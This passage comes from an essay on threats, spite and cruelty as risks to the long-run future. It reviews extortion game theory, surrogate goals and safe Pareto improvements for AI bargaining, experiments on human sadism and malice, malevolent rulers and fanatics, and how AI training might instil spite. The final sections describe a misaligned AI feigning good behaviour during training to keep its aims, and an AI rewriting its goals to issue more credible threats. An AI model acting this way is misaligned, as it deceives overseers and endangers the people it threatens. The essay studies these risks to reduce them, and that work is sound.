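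Macé and colleagues suggest that selection could favour spite because others give way to an agent that they expect to accept large losses in a conflict. But in the example, an agent that always wanted the victim to lose would gain 60*w* − 5 from the harm even after the victim had paid, so paying would be pointless unless it also protected the victim. Extortion therefore favours vengeful agents, which want to hurt only those who refuse them, over indiscriminately malicious ones.

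It also matters whether victims can see the preference. If they can't tell vengeful threateners from bluffers, and think that fewer than half of all threateners are committed, they refuse to pay anyone. The vengeful threatener then does the harm and loses 5 units, while a bluffer loses nothing. If a fraction *q* of victims can recognise vengefulness and pay, the vengeful threatener earns 30*q* − 5(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive if *q* is more than 1/7. If victims think that more than half of threateners are committed, those who can't tell the difference pay everyone, and bluffers do as well as the vengeful.

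Economists have studied this kind of selection in models where agents rationally pursue their preferences, but those preferences spread according to the material success they bring. Macé and colleagues cite Alex Possajennikov (2000) and Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel (2007) for the finding that spite can spread in settings with "strategic substitution", where the harder one side pushes, the less the other gains by pushing back. The game of Chicken is an example, because daring becomes less attractive as the other driver becomes more likely to dare.

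A simple market with invented numbers shows how the advantage arises. Two firms make the same product at no cost, and each unit sells for 12 minus the total number they produce. A spiteful firm values its rival's losses as much as its own gains.

| | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm is spiteful | 16 | 16 |
| A is spiteful and B knows it | 18 | 9 |
| A is spiteful and B doesn't know it | 12 | 8 |
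| Both are spiteful and know it | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary firms make 4 units each. A spiteful firm makes 6 to drive the price down, and a rival that expects this cuts its own production to 3. Spite is profitable here as a commitment device, because the rival cuts production in response. If the rival doesn't know about the spite, it keeps making 4 units, and the spiteful firm earns less than an ordinary one would. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a general version of this result in 2007. According to Macé and colleagues, selection in such models doesn't favour caring about other people's payoffs if nobody can observe the preference. By contrast, attacks that improve the attacker's rank can succeed even if the victims never learn who was responsible.

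An agent's goals might also change without selection. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an advanced AI might rewrite its own goals to make more effective threats or to resist blackmail. Others would again have to be able to observe its goals at least partly. A goal adopted for bargaining is dangerous because the agent then really holds it, and may have made it hard to remove so that others would believe it was real.

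Spite also makes a conflict harder to settle once it has begun. In the extortion example, a committed threatener with no spite would accept any payment rather than do the harm, and the victim would pay up to 60 to prevent it. If each side counts the other's losses as gains at half weight, the threatener needs at least about 17, and the victim will pay no more than about 38. If each counts them at full weight, both limits are 27.5, so no payment leaves both better off, and better inspection and stronger contracts can't help. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) makes a similar distinction between conflicts that AI systems would themselves regret and conflicts that seem harmful only to humans.

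Making an agent less spiteful may lead its rivals to offer it worse terms. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because the rivals may not know about the change or may have already made their commitments.

### What threats could do to moral trade

Many hopes for the long-run future rest on moral trade, in which groups with different values make deals that leave each more satisfied. In their essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that threats could undermine these hopes. After an ordinary trade, neither side thinks the deal made the world worse. But after Alice's threat to the animals, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, she spends his resources on things he considers worthless. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose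 most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

How bad executed threats would be depends partly on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. On some moral views, additional good things add less and less value, up to a ceiling, while there is no limit to how bad things can get. On such a view, a tiny share of resources spent on executed threats could outweigh everything good in the future. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight would be much less worried about a tiny share, unless suffering took far fewer resources to produce than happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure which view is correct, and conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats even if this requires large sacrifices.

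They also say that they have not studied threats in depth and that little has been published on them, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. Their argument gives a good reason to worry about executed threats, but it doesn't show how often threats would be carried out. In the extortion example, nobody does any harm if victims can reliably tell committed threateners from bluffers. Agents that understood one another well might make many threats and carry out very few, which would leave extortion as the main problem.

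### Refusal and law

The simplest defence is never to give in. If threateners know that a victim will always refuse, an ordinary threatener loses 5 by committing itself and gains nothing, so it has no reason to do so. This works only if the threatener learns of the policy before committing itself. Otherwise, the victim loses 60 instead of 30.

Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, adds that a policy of refusal makes threateners worse off, so they might try to discourage it by punishing anyone who adopts it. He doesn't consider this a decisive objection. A further weakness is that refusal deters only threateners who want the payment. A threatener with *w* above 1/12 loses nothing by its own standards when the victim refuses, and may be glad of a reason to carry out the threat.

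Someone who refuses all threats also has to recognise them, and Baumann thinks it is quite difficult to tell threats from mutually beneficial trade. Lawmakers have the same problem. Most legal systems ban many forms of blackmail, but Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness distresses her. No legal system has yet drawn a line that rules out every threat to destroy something of value, which they take as a sign that it may be very hard to draw such a line objectively. They also doubt that everyone would accept a law that ruled out all these threats.

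A narrower law, such as a ban on creating minds in order to torture them, would be easier to define and would cover some of the worst threats. It would still need an enforcer stronger than the threatener. Great powers have no such enforcer today, and independent civilisations might not have one either.

### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

Baumann himself proposes redirecting threats rather than stopping them. Suppose someone who might face death threats also starts to care intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening murder. If the victim refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a harmless piece of metal. Baumann calls the new aim a surrogate goal. Humans can't easily change what they care about, so he mainly intends the idea for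 advanced AI systems that act for themselves or for people.

In the extortion example, suppose the victim lets an AI agent decide, and the agent treats the sphere as a loss of 60. Suppose also that the threatener would lose 4.9 by making the sphere, instead of the 5 it would lose by carrying out the original threat. The threatener should then threaten to make the sphere, because it is as likely to get its 30 units as before and loses slightly less if the agent refuses. With 40% of threateners committed, the agent refuses and the committed ones make spheres. The victim's average loss falls from 24 to zero.

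With 60% committed, however, the agent has to pay the 30, just as it would to prevent real harm. If its owner told it to refuse because spheres hurt nobody, it would be treating spheres as less important than murder, and extortionists would go back to threatening murder. Surrogate goals therefore prevent the harm from executed threats but not the extortion itself, as Baumann acknowledges.

It is also difficult to convince extortionists that the agent has the goal. People judge what others want largely by what they do, and an agent that never uses resources to prevent platinum spheres in everyday life gives little sign of caring about them. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* says that the agent could make the goal credible by wasting some resources on it, or that its designers could make all its goals open to inspection.

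The extortionist may also find it easier to kill someone than to make the metal sphere, for reasons the victim doesn't know. The victim can make the surrogate easier to threaten, but only by making extortion more attractive. Threats that affect several people are a further problem, because a death threat puts pressure on the victim's whole family, while a threat to make the sphere puts pressure only on the victim unless the relatives adopt related goals. Clifton also warns that an agent that really cares about spheres has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate. Each new surrogate would have to be more tempting to threaten than the last, so the agent might end up giving away far more than with only one.

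The proposal works worst against spiteful threateners. If carrying out the sphere threat loses the threatener only 0.1 units less than carrying out the real harm, any threatener with *w* above 1/600 prefers to threaten the real harm, because it would get some satisfaction from carrying that out. A threatener with *w* above 1/12 would prefer the real harm even if it lost nothing by carrying out the sphere threat. The victim's agent could respond by paying less readily when the threat is real. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) mention this option in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, but note that it could make the agent's behaviour worse if the threatener ignored the surrogate goal.

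Their paper reports the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a harmless substitute that would cost the threatener the same. In one, a rival threatens either to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business or to burn $100, unless the business leaves the local market. They tried to make models give in to both threats equally often. Simply telling models to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked much better, as did a three-step method in which one prompt detects a surrogate threat, another rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and a third asks for a decision without mentioning surrogate goals.

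Oesterheld and colleagues also wrote 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In these situations, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. These results show that a model can respond to the two kinds of threat in the same way without its choices changing much when money might burn for other reasons. They don't show that a threatener would believe the model had the goal and switch targets. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and could only give in or refuse. A real business might respond to hostile advertisements with favourable ones, and nobody knows what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

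### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, a more general idea of which surrogate goals are one example. A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits at least one party and harms none. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a *safe* Pareto improvement as a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Nobody has to predict who would have won or agree on what would be fair.

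*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. Each driver may expect the other to swerve, and then neither will agree to decide by coin toss. So before they play, they agree to treat their moves only as signals and to turn each pair of signals into a real outcome by a fixed rule.

| Moves | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
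|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| The first dares, the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first swerves, the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same strategic problem and should play the same way, but no outcome is worse for either. The extra value comes from a move that gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing, which the second player would never normally choose. The first player can then give some of the 8 to the second. If both dare, the result is a lottery between a crash and both swerving, instead of a certain crash.

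Another version is "renegotiation", which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops for agents that can base their commitments on one another's. The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates it with two parties negotiating over the values of a future AI. One demands a 50% share for its values, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Under renegotiation, they make the same demands but agree that if the demands clash, both will try to seize control without using the device.

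The guarantee depends on players bargaining as they would have without the agreement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally assumes this for games with the same structure. In practice, drivers who know that a crash will be mild may swerve less often. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks each side will take part only if the agreement doesn't encourage the other to demand more, but it has not settled how to define or check that condition.

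The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size they studied, and found that letting the players pay each other made improvements available much more often. But it also tended to make choosing between improvements harder, because the players could then disagree about the payments. Oesterheld has raised the deeper question of why agents should adopt the improved version of their original strategies instead of abandoning those strategies for something else.

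Even if safe Pareto improvements appeal to everyone, hasty decisions could rule them out. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the equivalent of only about two and a half people worked full-time on safe Pareto improvements in 2026.

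A safe improvement also has to leave every party at least as well off by that party's own standards. This is easy when the threatener doesn't care about the harm, since replacing it with something harmless leaves the threatener no worse off. A vengeful threatener would see losing its revenge as a loss, and would agree only if it got something else it wanted at least as much.

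## Cruelty, revenge and fanaticism in humans

Threats are most dangerous when they come from people who would be glad to carry them out. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure how common such people are, mostly by giving volunteers a chance to do small amounts of harm. The evidence on whether cruel people come to power is mainly historical, and there is much less of it.

### Everyday sadism

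*Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) tested whether people who say they enjoy hurting others act accordingly. In the first study, 71 psychology students filled in a questionnaire with items such as "Hurting people is exciting", then chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring the pain of ice water. Those who chose to kill bugs received a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, but the students heard crunching and believed they had ground up the bugs.

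About 27% of the students chose to kill bugs themselves, and this group had the highest average sadism score. Among high scorers, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose a different job. Low scorers felt much the same whichever job they chose.

In the second study, another 71 students played a reaction game against an opponent who did not exist. The winner of each round could blast the loser with loud noise, but the fictitious opponent never did. Some students could deliver a blast immediately, while others first had to count letters in several paragraphs of nonsense. Among those who could blast immediately, students who scored high on sadism, psychopathy or narcissism did so more. Sadism was the only one of these traits clearly associated with doing the tedious counting in order to blast the opponent.

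Buckels and colleagues conclude that only sadists will go to some trouble to hurt an innocent person, but their evidence is weak. The group that had to work to hurt someone had fewer than 40 students. Once the analysis allowed for the other traits, chance alone would produce a link with sadism at least as strong as theirs about 8% of the time. The result with the bugs is also fragile, because it is statistically significant only when the analysis adjusts for gender and fear of bugs.

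*The next distinction without a difference* (Blötner and Mokros, 2023) questions whether sadism and psychopathy questionnaires measure different things, and a 2024 follow-up supported its doubts. If these doubts are justified, many of these "sadists" may be callous people who don't mind hurting others, rather than people who want to hurt them. The letter-counting task was a good way to tell the two apart, but unfortunately few students did it.

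Sadistic behaviour depends on circumstances as well as personality. *People behave more sadistically when they're bored* (Young, 2022) reports on research that found boredom to be an overlooked cause.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

Economists measure malice by what people will pay to act on it. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people into groups of four and let them gamble for money. Two members of each group also received extra money, based only on the alphabetical order of their surnames. Everyone could then anonymously destroy other people's winnings, paying between 2p and 25p for each pound destroyed. Although nobody could gain by it, 62.5% of participants did so, and the average participant lost nearly half of their earnings.

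Much of this probably came from envy or a sense of injustice. Most participants took the most from the richest player, and those who had received no gifts cared whether the others deserved their money. *Fear the Evil Eye* describes a later experiment by Zizzo in which only one randomly chosen person's decision took effect. Almost half the participants still chose to destroy money, and they eliminated about 23% of what the others had earned.

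Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh designed the "joy of destruction" game to rule out envy. Two players start with equal amounts on average, and each can destroy some of the other's money. In one version, the victim always knows who was responsible. In another, a random draw may also destroy the money, so the victim can't be sure the other player was responsible. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had people play a similar game only once and charged them for destroying money. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews these experiments and the many that followed.

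The table shows how much the results depend on the situation. The figures come from different experiments, so only the large gaps mean much.

| Situation | How often people chose to do harm |
|---|---|
| The other person can do nothing, and helping costs the same as harming | 3.3% |
| Both can destroy, and the victim will know who did it | 8.5–10% |
| Both can destroy, but the loss might be bad luck | 26–40% |
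| Only one player can disable the other | 0–4% |
| Either player can disable the other by striking first | about 50–78% |
| Two players take turns to steal from each other at a cost | 60% |

Fear explains a large part of the difference. When only one player could strike, that player had nothing to fear and almost never struck. When both could strike, many attacked to protect themselves, and most of them switched to a shield when the experimenters offered one. Fear also seems to matter in the joy of destruction game, where more than half of those who destroyed money expected their partner to do the same. But destroying the partner's money gave them no protection, so the destruction looks more like revenge in advance than self-defence.

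*Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková et al., 2024) reports the cleanest test of unprovoked malice, using a broadly representative sample of Slovak adults. Participants could pay 20 cents to destroy €1 of a stranger's money, pay 20 cents to give the stranger €1, or do nothing. The stranger could not affect them. Only 3.3% paid to destroy money, while 14.7% paid to give it. When both options were free, 5.1% chose to destroy money.

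In an earlier sample, participants could destroy a partner's money but not help the partner, and 13% destroyed the money of a partner who left theirs alone. Bauer and colleagues suspect that people look nastier than they are in games where the only possible action is to harm someone, but their own follow-up gives this little support. With a stranger who could do nothing, 4% destroyed money when they had no option to help and 3.2% did when they had one. Whether the other person seems like an opponent may matter more.

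*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with about 24,000 participants and found that people destroyed money in about 30% of cases. It found no sign that journals had inflated this figure by favouring dramatic results. But the average is misleading because it mixes people who attack a harmless stranger with people who retaliate in a feud.

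### Punishing people who cooperate

People also harm others for being helpful. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a ten-round game in fixed groups of four. Each round, players received 20 tokens and could put any number into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, including the giver, so the giver lost 0.6 and the group received 1.6. After seeing what the others had given, players could spend one token to remove three from another player.

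In every city, some players punished those who had given little. In Boston, almost nobody punished people who had given at least as much as they had themselves, but in some other cities players punished such people as harshly as those who gave little. Cooperation was much lower in cities where players punished cooperators more. Students in Boston contributed 90% of their tokens on average, compared with 29% in Athens.

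Revenge is the most likely motive for punishing cooperators. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished cooperators more in the next, presumably because they guessed that cooperators had punished them. The game did not reveal who had punished whom. Herrmann and colleagues suggest several other motives, including a wish to end up with more than the other players and resentment of people whose generosity made others look bad. Some players may have meant to encourage larger contributions.

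Students punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* notes that China is an exception, because it has few political freedoms but students in Chengdu rarely punished cooperators. The study covered only one city in most countries, so it can't show that better courts make people less vengeful. Students aren't the only people who punish cooperators. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* describes experiments with 1,762 adults in 15 very different populations, several of which were willing to punish people for being too generous.

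### From small harms to large ones

Someone who pays 20 cents to destroy €1 of a stranger's money values that loss at 20 cents or more. In the earlier extortion example, a threatener needed to value the victim's losses at only a twelfth of their size to carry out the threat willingly. If the Slovak results applied at higher stakes, about 3–5% of adults would meet this condition even when they had nothing against the victim. The range runs from the share who destroyed money at a cost to the share who destroyed it for free.

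It is very doubtful that the results apply at higher stakes. Many people who would take a euro from a stranger as a prank would be horrified at the idea of breaking the stranger's finger. Losing money that an experimenter has just handed out also causes barely any suffering.

However, laboratory experiments leave out most of what leads people to extreme cruelty, such as hatred, war and years of propaganda. Some field studies in Jeon and Mago's review come a little closer to these conditions. Among herders in southern Namibia, 40% of those from poor grazing areas destroyed a partner's money, compared with 23% of those from better areas. Slovak teenagers tended to copy classmates who had destroyed money, and were more than twice as likely to copy them if the victim belonged to the Roma minority. If their classmates had behaved peacefully, they hardly discriminated against Roma.

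Large atrocities do not require many sadists. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that shot tens of thousands of Jews, and concluded that most of the men took part out of conformity and deference to authority. The experiments therefore give some idea of how common a taste for harm is, but not of how many people would join in a massacre, which may depend more on who gives the orders and what the orders are.

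### Whether avengers want to prevent anything

In a 2019 review of research on revenge, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues concluded that deterrence may be one of the weakest immediate motives. People who take revenge often say they did it to stop the offender from doing the same again, but if that were their real aim, they would accept a painless way to prevent it. Buhler uses the review to argue that people often want wrongdoers to suffer for no further purpose.

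Jackson and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence. When people decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to how bad the offence was than to whether the punishment will prevent another one. In economic games, they take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Vengeful people also tend to feel less safe from future harm than others, which would be odd if they saw revenge as protection. People do mention deterrence when asked to explain why they took revenge, but Jackson and colleagues treat this largely as an excuse people think of later.

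The finding about safety is the least convincing, because frightened people may become vengeful to protect themselves. Behaviour in one-off games is better evidence, although players may be following habits they learned among people they meet every day. According to the review, people also feel better about revenge when it has changed the offender for the better. Some avengers may therefore want the offender to understand and repent, and a sincere apology might satisfy them.

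Vengefulness could still have evolved because it deterred attackers, as Buhler suggests, even if avengers rarely have deterrence in mind.

People tend to match the punishment to the offence, which limits ordinary revenge. Someone who wants a burglar imprisoned for three years does not want him imprisoned for three million. But feuds can exceed this limit if each side considers its own retaliation fair and the other side's excessive.

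### Punishment without end

Doctrines of eternal punishment have no such limit. Some Christian theologians have argued that any sin against an infinitely great God deserves infinite punishment. Thomas Aquinas taught that the blessed in heaven would see the sufferings of the damned and rejoice in them. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American preacher, wrote that "the sight of hell torments will exalt the happiness of the saints forever". Neither man considered this cruel, because both believed the suffering was just.

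Such beliefs are still common. In a 2021 survey by the Pew Research Center, 62% of American adults said they believed in hell. But many believers find the idea dreadful. Even those who approve of hell may think that punishing sinners is God's job, in which case they have no reason to do it themselves.

People who would want someone to create a hell if none existed are a particular concern. David Althaus, who researches risks from malevolent and fanatical people, reports that 22% of the religious participants he surveyed in a pilot study at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, "we should create hell in order to punish all the sinners". This is far more than the share of Slovak adults who paid to hurt a stranger. However, agreeing didn't require participants to give anything up, and some may have agreed as a way to express their faith. A pilot study also can't show how common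 the view is among believers in general.

A few people have acted on ideas like this. Human rights investigators have reported that Iranian officials ordered the rape of women prisoners to keep them out of heaven. If the reports are accurate, the officials were trying to make the women suffer eternally, in addition to what they could inflict themselves.

### Why conditional cruelty may matter more

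Many people want the guilty to suffer, though few want everyone to. Suppose that one person in a thousand is a sadist who would hurt anybody, and that one in ten wants endless punishment for the worst 5% of humanity. The chance that a randomly chosen ruler would want a randomly chosen person to suffer would then be 0.1% from sadism and 0.5% (10% of 5%) from a wish to punish. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a common wish to hurt some people can be more dangerous than a rare wish to hurt anyone.

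People with conditional aims also find it easier to gain support. A sadist who might hurt anyone has to hide that desire and has few reliable friends. Someone who wants only heretics or traitors to suffer can say so in public, treat everyone else kindly and be admired for having principles. Supporters can write this wish into law and teach it to their children. The wish may also survive careful thought better than sadism, because people are less likely to be ashamed of wanting justice than of enjoying cruelty.

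Unconditional sadists would be far worse than believers in retribution in one respect, because they would have a reason to create new victims and so could fill any amount of space with suffering. A believer in retribution usually wishes there were fewer sinners, so the number of guilty people limits the punishment. But that number could be very large. Even without creating new victims, a regime that condemned ten billion unbelievers and could keep them alive indefinitely would eventually cause far more suffering than the world has ever contained.

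### Malevolent rulers

In 2020 Althaus and Baumann argued that people with malevolent personalities are a serious danger to the long-run future. They use "malevolent" to mean high in psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate others) and sadism. Such people tend to crave power and will lie, betray and kill to get it, so they may be over-represented among rulers, especially where a leader can take office by force. Althaus and Baumann cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who were together responsible for tens of millions of deaths.

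Technology could make such a ruler much harder to remove. Every dictator so far has needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or plot a coup. A ruler who replaced them with obedient machines would no longer need their consent. Althaus and Baumann worry most about technologies that could also keep a tyrant's aims in force after the tyrant dies.

The evidence that malevolent people are more likely to become rulers is suggestive at best. Psychologists have asked historians to fill in personality questionnaires about Hitler, and Iraqis who lived under Saddam Hussein to fill them in about him. The answers suggested marked sadism in both men. But anyone who knows what these rulers did is likely to describe them as cruel, whatever they were like in private. Researchers also chose them because they had done so much harm. To show that cruel people are more likely to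 become rulers, researchers would need similar ratings of a fair sample of rulers and of the rivals they defeated.

Studies of ordinary organisations provide only weak evidence of the same pattern. In 2019, Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. These findings may be poor evidence about revolutions and civil wars, where a willingness to kill is more useful.

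The argument is stronger for ruthlessness than for sadism. Ruthlessness helps people seize power, but enjoying the pain of others has no obvious use and could be a distraction. Most of the people who died under Mao starved in a famine that his policies caused but nobody planned. A ruler who is ruthless but not sadistic is terrible for the people alive at the time. But once he was secure and rich enough to feed everyone without giving anything up, he would have little reason to keep them hungry.

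Althaus and Baumann recommend research into tests of malevolence that a clever candidate can't cheat. Societies could use such tests to screen people for powerful positions. Existing questionnaires would be little help, because an ambitious sadist would deny finding it exciting to hurt people.

### Fanatics

Althaus has since written about ideological fanaticism, which he thinks may be as dangerous as malevolence. His examples include Nazism, Stalinism, Maoism, the Inquisition and Islamic State. The typical fanatic is absolutely certain of a doctrine, treats doubters as evil, refuses to compromise and is willing to use violence for a perfect future. Malevolent people often lead such movements, but many followers are not cruel by temperament and believe they are doing good.

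He gives two main reasons for concern. First, many people hope that humanity will think carefully about its values before it settles the distant future. Fanatics would resist this because their doctrines forbid such questioning. Second, fanatics often think that their enemies deserve extreme suffering. Selfish rulers might treat people well if paid to, but fanatical rulers who think mercy is a sin are harder to bargain with.

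A superintelligent adviser that corrected fanatics' false beliefs would change some of their minds, just as millions of people have left strict religions or lost faith in communism. But Althaus argues, probably rightly, that some fanatics would regard losing their faith as the worst thing that could happen to them. They might tell their AI systems to defend the faith, or to change the world until it matched their beliefs.

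Althaus's choice of examples also makes fanaticism look more uniformly harmful than it is. He wants a definition that fits ideologies known to have caused immense harm, so the link between fanaticism and harm partly follows from the definition. Some campaigners against slavery were also certain, uncompromising and willing to use violence. Movements often become less extreme over time. The Soviet Union released most of its political prisoners in the years after Stalin died, and China abandoned much of Maoism soon after Mao's death. Because both changes followed a leader's death, they are less reassuring if future leaders can live indefinitely.

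In an article for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare put the chance that a totalitarian regime will control the whole world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus thinks this is the wrong thing to estimate, because a regime could do enormous harm with only part of the future. Clare expects other countries to resist a rising totalitarian power, but Althaus observes that autocracies often help one another. He guesses that autocracies control 20–25% of the world economy, and that a coalition of them could keep a similar share of whatever humanity later settles. He thinks there may be a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will hold a significant part of the universe and cause astronomical suffering there.

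This estimate is little more than a hunch. It assumes that such regimes could keep their share for an extremely long time without reforming, collapsing or falling behind. Althaus also accepts that these regimes might cause fairly little suffering, since most people in China today, for example, are not persecuted.

### People who would destroy the world

Some fanatics want to destroy the world rather than rule it. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) classifies people who might cause a global catastrophe according to their goals, which include killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war and causing human extinction. Torres's earlier work had classified them by motive, but people with different motives can share a goal. For example, a radical environmentalist and a man with a grudge against humanity might both want everybody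 dead.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that fanatics can be organised and well funded. Its leader predicted a final war and hoped to hasten it. The cult recruited scientists, produced the nerve gas sarin and released it on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people. The death toll was not much higher partly because the sarin was impure and the cult spread it badly. Better technology could remove such obstacles.

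None of the four goals requires anyone to suffer for long, so most of these people seem unlikely to fill the future with suffering. Some who want humanity to die out see extinction as a way to end suffering. A failed attempt could still make things worse, for example by causing a war that brought a vengeful regime to power.

Torres also discusses "Agents of Doom", Luke Kemp's name for the governments, armed forces and companies that create most of the danger of a global catastrophe while pursuing profit or security. Torres wants researchers to study both groups. This seems right, because a lone misanthrope can do much more damage with a weapon that a government has already developed.

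### What restrains cruelty

Even in anonymous experiments, very few people pay to hurt a harmless stranger, and everyday life offers fewer chances to escape blame. Discussing the decision with others makes such harm rarer. In an experiment with Slovak students, Bauer and colleagues found that 4% of those who decided alone destroyed the money of a partner who had not destroyed theirs, compared with 2% of groups of three who had to discuss and agree on a decision. Of the few groups in which most members seemed to favour destruction beforehand, 89% decided against it.

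Groups can also make people crueller. In another version, each of the three students chose privately, and one choice picked at random became the group's decision. Nobody learned whose it was, and 13% of the students chose to destroy, compared with 7% when they sat together and could see one another's choices. Officials may therefore be less cruel when they must justify their decisions openly than when nobody can tell who made them.

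The decline of public torture is the longest-running evidence of restraint. In 1757 a large crowd in Paris watched executioners tear the flesh of Robert-François Damiens, who had stabbed the king, before horses pulled his body apart. In 1792 France adopted the guillotine, which its supporters recommended because it killed quickly. Buhler notes that public torture was common in ancient Rome and medieval Europe but is now rare. Many governments still torture prisoners, but they usually do it in secret and deny it, which suggests that they expect the public to disapprove.

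People may have become less cruel, or states may only have stopped putting cruelty on display. The second explanation would be less reassuring, because a new government could quickly bring the displays back. In the 2010s Islamic State filmed its executions and used the videos to attract recruits from dozens of countries, including some that had given up public executions generations earlier.

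## Harmful aims that arise in AI training

AI systems learn much of what they know from human writing, which contains plenty of cruelty and revenge. Their developers then train them to be helpful, but training rewards behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different aims. For example, a system trained to reach red doors in a maze might be seeking doors or red things. A system may therefore have learned an aim that nobody discovers until its circumstances change.

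### How training could produce spite

Besides spite's value as a commitment device, Macé and colleagues describe three ways training could make an AI system spiteful. Developers might reward it for beating rivals, it might imitate vengeful people, or it might generalise badly from what it has learned.

A system that developers reward only for winning can gain by damaging its rival even if it also harms itself, like the shopkeeper with a single competitor. The system's only aim may still be to win, in which case the damage isn't spiteful. Macé and colleagues think a system is more likely to acquire aims about what others want if it can directly observe what they want. Training might therefore teach a system to lower its rival's score for its own sake if the game displays that score, but probably not if the game hides it.

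Systems also learn by copying people. In the experiments described earlier, people often retaliated when they could gain nothing from it, and a system trained on such examples might learn to treat hurting offenders as worthwhile in itself. A system that copies human negotiators could also learn their tendency to overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss. Harmful aims learned by copying would mostly be conditional, applying only to people who seem to deserve harm.

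Bad generalisation is hard to catch because it concerns situations that never arose in training. Suppose several AI systems play a long series of games, and each follows the rule that anyone who cheats must be punished forever. If the threat works, nobody cheats, so nobody carries out the punishment. Training therefore cannot correct the rule's excessive harshness, and after release a system could apply it to the first person who seems to cheat. A plain wish to hurt cheats may also be easier to learn than a calculation of how much punishment would deter them.

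Macé and colleagues give no example of an AI system that has become spiteful in any of these ways, but some precautions would take little effort. Developers could score systems by their own results, replace many win-or-lose games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and remove vengeful examples from the training data. Testing for spite is harder because a useful system must sometimes act against people who cheat, for instance by refusing to deal with them again, and testers would have to tell this apart from spite.

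The precautions would matter most for a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. Such an AI might come to understand its training and behave well only to protect the aims it already had. If those aims grew out of its early habits, removing spite early could make a lasting difference. If early habits have little effect on final aims, developers would have to rely on choosing a better reward. Macé and colleagues don't know which is true, and aren't confident that anyone could make a misaligned AI less spiteful.

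### A reversed sign

In 2019 a programming error at OpenAI turned a training process against its purpose. Researchers were fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. As Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues explain in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people repeatedly chose the best of four continuations, and a second model learned from about 5,000 such choices to predict what people would like. Its prediction served as the reward. With no other constraint, GPT-2 would have drifted into nonsense that happened to score well, so the researchers subtracted a penalty:

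*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π*/*ρ*)

Here *r* is the predicted approval, *π* is the probability the model in training gives to a piece of text, *ρ* is the probability the original model gave it, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The model loses reward if it gives a high probability to text that the original would hardly ever have produced.

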